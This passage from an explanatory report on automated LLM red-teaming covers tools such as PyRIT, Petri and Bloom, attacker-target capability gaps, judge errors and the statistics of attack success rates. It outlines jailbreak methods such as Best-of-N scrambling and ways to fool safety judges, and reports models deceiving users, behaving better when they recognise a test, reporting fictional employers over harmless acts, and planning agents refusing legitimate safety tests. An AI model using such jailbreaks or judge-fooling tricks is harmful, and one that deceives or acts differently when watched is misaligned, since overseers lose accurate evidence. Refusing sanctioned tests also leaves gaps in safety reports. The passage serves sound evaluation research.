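Planning agents also sometimes refuse to run tests. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the study who also helped create PyRIT, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent's underlying model sometimes mistook a legitimate test for a harmful request. Heavily safety-trained models are especially likely to refuse when the subject is self-harm or weapons of mass destruction. According to Help Net Security, this is why the team chose a Kimi model. If a planning agent refuses to test a category and the operator doesn't notice, the report may show no failures in that category only because it was never tested.

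### Petri and Bloom

The attacks described so far mostly try to get content that the target should refuse to produce. A model can also misbehave without anyone asking it to, for example by lying to a user or switching off a system that monitors it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for finding such behaviour. Its attacker model, called an auditor, puts the target into an invented situation and observes what it does.

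Each audit starts from a seed instruction, which briefly describes the situation and what to look for. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode to find out whether the target will support destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's instructions and the user's messages. It can also give the target tools, such as email or a file system, and simulate their results, so no real email is sent.

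The auditor can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch. For example, if the target urges the user not to empty a savings account for a sudden trip, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous holiday without mentioning the savings. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as deception and sycophancy. It also rates the audit itself, for instance on how realistic the situation was.

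An auditor looking for deception this way has to limit how much pressure it applies, because a lie told under heavy pressure is little evidence that the target would lie unprompted. A jailbreaking attacker trying to extract a password doesn't have this constraint, since the target should never reveal the password. Anthropic reports that some early versions of its auditor pushed too hard, while others gave up after one setback. The company improved the balance by rewriting the auditor's instructions but still calls it imperfect.

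Anthropic first used Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. To limit bias, five models from three companies took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave each target model 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The use of outside judges matters because Anthropic makes both Petri and Claude, but Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

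Some models also tried to report wrongdoing by fictional employers, occasionally when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models were responding partly to how the story was framed rather than to actual harm. Other behaviour in invented scenarios may have the same cause.

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A target model's average score for a behaviour depends on how many of the seed instructions could elicit it, and that number is largely arbitrary.

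A larger problem is that capable models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the existing seed instructions and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the classifier and the revisions together reduced how often targets said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. A target might still suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much that had changed.

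With greater realism, some targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that the targets sometimes missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that the target declined to misbehave or that it missed the opportunity. In this round, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and Grok 4 again stood out for deceiving users.

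Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic had moved Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, along with the release of Petri 3.0. Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on called Dish tests a model inside the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the agent's real instructions and tools. By 10 May, Petri had reached version 3.0.9.

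*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) argues that auditors that must invent everything tend to produce contrived and inconsistent situations. It instead starts with the record of a real coding session and lets the auditor continue from there.

Petri can find a surprising behaviour but isn't designed to measure how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for that purpose. The researcher describes one behaviour. One model analyses the description, a second invents situations that might bring the behaviour out, a third plays them through with the target, and a fourth scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom doesn't roll conversations back, because repeated attempts to elicit the behaviour would inflate the rate.

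Bloom produces new situations on every run, so researchers must report its settings along with its results. Gupta and colleagues released results for 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions. To check the method, they instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the newest version, which runs on Petri's auditor, target and judge.

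### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Gupta and colleagues also had four models play through the same situations. For one odd behaviour, increasing pep, the difference between the altered model and the ordinary one was about 6 points with most of them, but 1 point with GPT-5. A team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely there.

Panfilov and colleagues studied this dependence on the attacker in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so the team first trained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Each attacker then tried to get targets to answer 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the team used the most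 successful attack method for each pair.

Better test scores went with better attacks, and also with better defence. What mattered most was the gap between the two models, which the team defined as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The logit stretches out the ends of the scale, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. For the typical target in the study, the fitted relationship was

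logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. Putting that score and a higher one into the formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |

The same target can look fragile or fairly safe depending on which attacker the tester picks. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also closely matched the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's attackers are far more capable than the best one in the study.

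Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, perhaps because Meta had trained them to refuse so readily that they also refused some harmless requests. So safety training can outweigh general ability. The study can't fully separate the effects of the two, because developers rarely disclose how much safety training a model has received. Even so, if a tester keeps the same attacker while the targets become more capable, success rates may fall just because the targets have improved.

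The most capable models often refuse to act as attackers, which limits the obvious remedy of using the strongest one available. Dreadnode chose Kimi K2, which avoided the refusals and was also newer and generally stronger than Llama Scout. Given Panfilov and colleagues' results, a high success rate was to be expected.

A model's general ability doesn't fully determine how well it finds failures. GPT-5 was among the leading models of 2025, yet it did poorly at bringing out the peppy behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was best at simulating technical environments, while Claude Opus 4.1 was best at drawing behaviour out in conversation. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics. They suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion, though the scores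 come from a multiple-choice test, which doesn't measure persuasion directly.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material testers give it. Two teams using the same auditor model on the same target could therefore get different results.

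## How a response is judged a failure

In most runs nobody reads the replies before the tool calculates its percentages, so the scorer's mistakes go straight into the reported figures.

### Rules, classifiers and model judges

The simplest scorer is a fixed rule, such as one that treats the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. PyRIT began with fixed rules, as Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers*. They are fast and always give the same verdict on the same text. They work best when the failure has a fixed form, such as a leaked access key. Microsoft's *pyrit score* also lists rules that look for words connected with making anthrax, fentanyl or nerve agents. These are less dependable because a safety leaflet may use some of the same words as a recipe.

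PyRIT can call a trained classifier, Microsoft's Azure content filter, which gives a text or image separate ratings for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The filter is quick and consistent, but it has no category for leaked business plans or bad legal advice.

A model judge is a language model used as the scorer. It is the most flexible kind of scorer because the tester can define a new kind of failure in a sentence or two. However, it is slower than other scorers and may give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats this randomness as a source of error separate from the randomness of the target.

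Testers can combine scorers, and the rule for combining them affects which errors occur. If one positive verdict out of three is enough, the combination catches more real failures but also includes the false alarms of all three. Requiring all three to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. PyRIT can also reverse a verdict, so that "the target did not refuse" is counted as "the attack succeeded", although the two are not equivalent.

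### Four verdicts that a single score can hide

A "successful" attack may be one where the target did not refuse, where it produced content on the forbidden topic, where that content was correct and useful, or where harm would follow. A scorer can often recognise a refusal from the reply alone. Judging correctness may take an expert. Judging harm also requires facts that aren't in the reply, such as who is asking and what that person could easily have found elsewhere.

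Four awkward cases show how the verdicts come apart:

| What the target returns | Did it refuse? | Forbidden content? | Correct and useful? | Would harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work | No | Yes | No | Probably not the harm intended |
| A refusal that mentions the secret password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the password protects something |
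| A story in which a character explains a crime | No | Depends on the detail | Depends on whether the method works | Depends on the method and the reader |
| An error message from a filter | Unknown | None delivered | Nothing to assess | Not from this reply |

A developer may reasonably count weapon instructions that are too inaccurate to use as a failure, because the target tried to comply and a later model with better knowledge might get the details right. Someone estimating the present danger should not count them. In medical advice, the error itself can cause the harm, as with a wrong dose. A scorer that records a failure only when the content is accurate would miss it.

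Model judges can misclassify refusals that leak information. *MetaBreak* (2025) examined errors by SORRY-Bench, a judge trained to recognise successful jailbreaks. Some replies began with harmful content, then abruptly stopped and urged the user to be positive and kind. The judge marked them as safe, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the ending. The same study found many replies that neither refused nor contained anything harmful. A scorer that checks only for refusals would count those as successful jailbreaks.

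When a response is written as fiction, a judge needs to check what information remains without the characters and plot. A vague scene about a burglary provides no more help than a crime novel. If the dialogue contains a working procedure, that procedure is just as useful as it would be outside the story.

The judging method can substantially change an attack's measured success rate. *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer* (2025) reports a 93.8% success rate for an attack when a single model judged the responses by loose criteria. The rate was 73.2% when a jury of several models also had to consider whether each answer was complete, specific, sound and usable. Because both the number of judges and the criteria changed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

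### Blocked replies and missing verdicts

When a filter blocks a reply completely, PyRIT counts it as a refusal without using a model to judge it, according to Microsoft's *true false scorers*. If the filter removed only part of the reply, the judge model scores the rest. Counting blocked replies as refusals makes sense when testing a finished product, since the user never sees the blocked text. But it can mislead a tester who wants to know about the model itself. The model may have written exactly what the attacker wanted before the filter stopped it, or the filter may have blocked the request before the model received it.

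Microsoft says that PyRIT's numerical scorers return 0, the lowest score, when a reply is blocked, has another kind of error, or is in a format the scorer can't read. An image sent to a text-only scorer would therefore count as a failed attack. PyRIT records the reason beside the score, but a percentage calculated from the scores omits it. If 100 probes produce 8 successes, 72 failed attacks and 20 technical errors, the success rate is 8% when the errors count as failed attacks and 10% when the tester excludes them.

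Other tools keep some of these cases separate. Inspect marks a case as unscored if it can't read a verdict in the judge's output, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a test from a company that sells AI software, marks a result as inconclusive if a content filter blocks the material on its way to the judge. Excluding such cases can also bias the rate, though, because a filter is most likely to block the most harmful replies.

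Some filters are hard to detect because a web service may return a filtered reply with the status code for an ordinary success. Palo Alto Networks' *Error Signals* tells users of the company's red-teaming product to write their own check for this, because the product can't recognise every service's way of reporting a block.

### How scorer errors change a reported rate

Suppose a target fails in 200 of 10,000 replies, a true failure rate of 2%. The scorer flags 90% of the failures (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 3% of the 9,800 safe replies (its false-positive rate, or FPR). It therefore flags 180 failures and 294 safe replies, or 474 in total. The reported failure rate is 4.74%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged replies are safe.

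The general formula adds the two groups. If the true failure rate is θ, then

observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by (TPR − FPR) gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the formula gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for correcting the results of imperfect screening tests.

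*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and shows that the bias can go in either direction. The scorer in the example overstates failure rates below about 23% and understates higher ones. It would report a true rate of 50% as 46.5%. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate falls from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 4.74% to 3.87%.

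The correction is undefined if the scorer flags safe and harmful replies equally often, because it then divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a scorer better than random guessing. If the scorer is only slightly better, the denominator is small and magnifies every error in the other figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable.

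When failures are rare, even with a good scorer, a small error in the tester's estimate of the FPR can cause a large error in the corrected failure rate. In the example, the true FPR is 3%. An estimate of 2% would give a corrected failure rate of 3.1%, an estimate of 4% would give 0.9%, and an estimate of 5% would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

The TPR and FPR must also be the same in the test run as in the human-labelled sample that the tester used to measure them. The share of harmful replies can differ between the run and the sample, because the tester calculates the TPR only from harmful replies and the FPR only from safe ones. But if the safe replies in the new run are harder to judge, as they could easily be with a new attack or target, the FPR will rise and the correction will be wrong.

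### StrongREJECT and later studies of judges

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT. An empty jailbreak gets past a model's refusal but produces nothing useful. One version of StrongREJECT is a trained judge that scores each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1, so it can distinguish degrees of compliance that a search for "Sorry" would miss.

Later studies found that judges were sensitive to style and open to manipulation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reviews several from 2025. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that starting an answer with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Li and colleagues tried 15 ways of attacking judges, and the strongest made judges pass every harmful output as safe. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues described target models whose deceptive answers sounded harmful enough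 to fool a judge.

Schwinn and colleagues then ran their own test, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test cases, on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods, including PAIR, plain requests and Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful. StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

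By that standard, only 1,437 of the flagged replies, about 22%, were harmful. The paper gives that percentage for the harmless replies instead, but the counts are more plausible because it also reports that low scores were the most common.

The researchers next built a balanced set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and tested four other judges on it: Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. Guessing would be right half the time. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for judging a reply harmful didn't help much. On Llama's replies to one attack, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its best result for any attack on that model was 64%.

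Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer. The judges did better when the researchers kept only the 41 requests easiest to judge, but their average accuracy was still only 70%.

These figures come from a difficult selection of replies, because the researchers labelled only those that StrongREJECT had flagged and so left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. A judge could do no better than chance on these replies and still be right about most replies in an ordinary run. The result still matters because an attack success rate is calculated from flagged replies. The selection also left out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study can't show how often it missed them. All four judges tested date from 2024 or earlier.

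The errors affected Best-of-N most because it made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each could produce a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Even with a false positive rate of 3%, 25 safe replies would produce at least one false alarm 53% of the time if the errors were independent.

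Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision doesn't account for failures the judge missed. In the 10,000-reply example, it would give 1.8%, because it removes the 294 false alarms but leaves out 20 real failures. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting the attack as a success. By default, however, PyRIT's multi-turn attacks stop at the first positive verdict.

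Judges differ widely in accuracy, so a poor result for one doesn't rule out another. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, tested three judges on 279 conversations. Two doctoral students in the field labelled the conversations independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers compared the judges by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of real failures caught, or TPR) and reaches 100% only if both do. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. The team chose GPT-OSS-20B and used its feedback to guide the attacker. With either of the other two judges, that feedback would have been much less accurate.

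### How PyRIT's own scorers perform

Microsoft's red team noticed similar mistakes in PyRIT. According to Song, judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and they missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite phrases. The team had only anecdotes, so it asked colleagues and outside specialists to write and grade examples, and had a few hundred examples after several months.

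Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* publishes the results. These three scorers all used GPT-4o as the judge:

| What the scorer asks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the target refuse? (answer reversed) | 76% | 96% | 85% |
| Is the objective achieved? (one version) | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Is the objective achieved? (another version) | 87% | 55% | 67% |

Checking whether the model refused catches nearly all successful attacks but produces more false alarms. Checking directly whether the objective was achieved gives more reliable positives but misses at least 30% of successes. The three scorers with the highest F1 all check only for refusal. PyRIT labels the scorer with the best F1 so that users can select it easily. Users who select it may therefore get a count of replies that weren't refusals, presented as a count of achieved objectives.

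In one published result for the refusal question, counts reconstructed from the reported figures show that the scorer correctly flagged 176 of 187 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 189 unsuccessful ones, a false positive rate of 24%. With those error rates, a target that actually failed 2% of the time would appear to fail about 26% of the time. The inflation would be smaller in a run where most safe replies were plain refusals, which this scorer classifies well. It would be larger with a target that often changes the subject politely, because the scorer would count each of those replies as a successful attack.

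Microsoft also compared the GPT-4o judge's severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of human graders. For violence, the judge was off by 0.16 on average, and its agreement with the graders was 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.6 is weak. For exploits, the average error was 0.34 and the agreement was 0.49. PyRIT usually produces these scores from a five-point scale, on which one step equals 0.25, so the judge's average error on exploits was larger than one step. A newer model might do better.

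The pattern fits what Microsoft's testers had already reported. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks such as identifying hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike recognising an insult, judging whether a plausible chemical procedure would work requires a specialist. In several operations, the team had to consult specialists because neither its own members nor a model could assess the content.

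### Calibration and expert review

Testers usually address scorer errors through calibration, comparing the scorer's verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies to estimate its error rates. PyRIT can do this with Microsoft's labeled examples or a team's own. It stores the results under an identifier for the scorer's configuration, including the judge model, its instructions and the settings that control randomness. Changing any of these creates a new identifier, and the old error rates no longer apply.

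Microsoft's examples are a good start, but replies from the team's own target are better evidence of how the scorer will perform on it. The labellers also need to answer the same question as the final report. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, people judged whether the model had tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. Even a judge that matched those labels perfectly would not show whether the content was useful.

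The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a weak judge and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 labels narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points. That range is far too wide for a failure rate of 2%. A tester would need roughly 1,100 labelled safe replies to measure a false positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the safe replies, so most of the labelled replies should be safe ones.

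A small human-labelled sample can leave a judge model's error rate too uncertain to detect rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside safety testing, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and corrected the resulting estimates with 164 pairs that people had labelled. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of about 3%, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be acceptable when similar pairs are common, but a safety tester with the same sample couldn't distinguish a 2% failure rate from zero.

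Experts cost more than ordinary labellers, so they usually review only some of the replies in a run. In the earlier example, they could read all 474 flagged replies in about 40 hours at five minutes each. This would remove the 294 false alarms, but the other 9,526 replies would still contain 20 real failures. A random sample of 500 of these replies would include about one failure. Experts are more likely to find these failures if they start with replies that scored just below the threshold, or with long answers that end in a refusal.

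## What an attack success rate measures

After a scorer judges the replies, the tool divides the number of successes by a total. The choice of total can change the result tenfold. Microsoft defines the attack success rate for its AI Red Teaming Agent as successful attacks divided by all attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published rates generally measure the share of objectives achieved, regardless of how many attempts each one took.

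Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 objectives and records 30 successes. The success rate per attempt is 30/1,000, or 3%. The rate per objective depends on how the successes are distributed. It is 30% if each success was on a different objective, but 3% if all ten attempts succeeded on three objectives and none succeeded on the rest. A developer might fix those three weaknesses one at a time, while a target that fails once in ten attempts on 30 different objectives probably needs a more general fix.

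Neither rate estimates how often ordinary customers will see a harmful reply. Microsoft warns that its runs represent only hostile users.

### What counts as an attempt

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses an "attempt-pooled" rate, which divides total successes across all cases by total attempts. This works well if every objective gets the same number of attempts, but many tools stop working on an objective after the first success. Suppose attacks on one objective always succeed, attacks on another always fail, and the limit is ten attempts per objective. The tool makes one attempt at the first and ten at the second, so the pooled rate is 1/11, or 9%, whereas a single attempt at each would have given 50%.

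Conversations raise a similar problem. If 100 conversations of five messages each produce 20 successes, the rate is 20% per conversation but 4% per message. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial, which makes sense because all its messages serve one attempt.

When a test uses several jailbreak templates, the success rate also depends on how their results are combined. If two templates each work on 30 of 100 objectives, with no overlap, a tester could report 60%, the share of objectives on which at least one template works, or 30%, the best rate of any single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found studies using the name "Top-1" for both measures. A tester who tries many templates and reports only the best one's rate also overstates it, because some of that template's lead is luck. Testing the template on new objectives removes that bias.

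### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Small probabilities grow quickly:

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
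| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts raised the success rate against the leading models of the time. The method makes simple random alterations to each request, such as scrambling letters or changing capitals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 requests when asked once in plain English. With up to 100 altered versions of each request, the rate was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%. People reviewed every reply that the scorer had flagged. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

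The simple formula does not fit these figures because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success per attempt. If that were true, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have risen to practically 100% after 10,000, but 22% of the requests had still not succeeded. Some requests are much harder than others, and a single average probability hides this. In the extreme case where 1% of objectives always succeed and 99% never do, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, and still only 1% of objectives have succeeded after a thousand attempts.

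Attempts can also depend on one another. A target set to choose its most likely words gives nearly the same reply each time, and Hughes and colleagues found that repeating plain requests at that setting barely helped. In PAIR or Crescendo, each message depends on earlier replies, so the formula doesn't describe the messages within a run. In the Best-of-N data, the number of attempts depended on earlier results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that the researchers drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped when one succeeded, so anyone fitting a curve to the data has to allow for the stopping rule.

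### Predicting the rate for a larger budget

A tester who can run only 100 attempts per objective may want to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with 1,000. One approach is to apply the formula to each objective separately, using its observed success rate. This corrects for differences in difficulty but tends to underestimate the attacker's success, because it treats any objective with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible.

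Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the error on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. The objective-by-objective method missed the true rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage points on average. Their own method missed by 1.7. It assumes that the objectives' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large budgets, this leads to a simple rule:

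share still unreached after *N* attempts = share unreached after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve. If an attack has reached 80% of objectives after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then 20% × (1/10)^0.4, or about 8%, should remain after 1,000.

The best attack for one number of attempts may not be the best for another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write hostile endings for prompts. They had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of requests according to one judge, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A ranking based on one attempt would therefore mislead a developer whose attackers can automate their attempts.

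Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent α rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a forecast that holds it constant would understate what a very persistent attacker can achieve. His model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on 100. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a hosted chatbot can't do.

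Biroli also distinguishes the number of different prompts from the number of replies drawn from each. A single count of attempts combines the two, so 100 attempts could mean 100 prompts sent once each or ten prompts sent ten times each. There is no reason to expect the same success rate from both. When Hughes and colleagues repeated prompts that had already worked, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

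A developer about to release a product faces a related question: whether any of a very large number of queries will cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. If the target answers each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

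A few unusual queries can dominate this result. Suppose one query in 100,000 works half the time and the others never work. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen queries has only a 1% chance of including it, but a service that receives all 100,000 has a 50% chance of failing. Jones and colleagues therefore extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities from a small test to estimate the maximum in a larger set.

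One test of this forecasting method used requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for spotting a danger early, though a forecast of 1% could still mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method relies on ten queries and assumes that later queries will resemble those in the test, which is not true when an attacker adapts to the target's replies. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of useful instructions.

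### Zero successes and small samples

The true success rate can be above zero even if a test finds no successes. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent attempts is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. For *n* independent attempts without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

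The usual error bar is wrong here. It is based on the standard error, √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate, so when *r* is zero the error bar has no width and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that such intervals missed the true rate too often, even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well near 0% and 100%. For zero out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Its upper end is slightly above 3% because the interval allows for error in both directions.

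The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval of 0% to 3.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on a model that had produced no harmful samples, and inevitably got a lower limit of zero. A test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the target's failure rate, but it can't show whether that rate is above zero.

All of these calculations assume independent attempts, but ten attempts at one objective are usually not independent. The earlier example had 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. If a tester treats all 1,000 as independent, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 4%. But if the successes came from three objectives on which all ten attempts succeeded, the repeated attempts added almost no information about other objectives. The tester then has three successes out of 100 objectives, and the interval is about 1% to 8%. Bowyer and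 colleagues found that methods that ignore this clustering produce intervals that are too narrow.

One remedy is to resample whole objectives, with all their attempts, and see how much the rate varies. *Cortex* does this but warns that if every objective gives the same result, the confidence interval shrinks to a point. When no attacks succeed, the interval therefore has to be calculated with a method designed for zero counts.

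### Why rates from different studies rarely match up

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't help if two studies have measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues say that rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each study measures its quantity accurately. They found prominent studies that did not meet one or the other condition.

One study reported success rates against Llama 2 of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a rival, GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each request, the researchers drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, and an automated scorer picked the most promising of the 392 for the final judge. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, got one reply. If each attempt independently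 had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old drug by three-year survival. GCG might still be worse, but we can't conclude that from these two percentages.

They then repeated part of the experiment with the same number of replies at every setting. The average chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. More randomness spread that chance over more requests. Many went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

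Repetition alone may explain much of the success of more elaborate attacks. When the team sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, 83% of the requests got at least one successful reply. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each against the same model, and the best reached 88%, while most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Even so, before claiming that a new attack works based on its best result in 50 attempts, researchers should show that it does better than sending the plain request 50 times.

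The objectives can also be poor examples of harm. That earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared its ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to break. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. Comparisons between subjects are also weak evidence, because the questions about crime may be easier or harder to get answered than those about hate speech.

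Scorer errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a fixed rule gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Comparison within one setup

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) responds to these problems by giving researchers a common toolbox of 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. It records the queries, time and computation each attack uses, so that researchers can compare attacks on equal budgets. The paper also reports that software errors affect published figures. Correcting how earlier programs split text into tokens, the units a model reads, raised GCG's measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the attack, model and requests unchanged.

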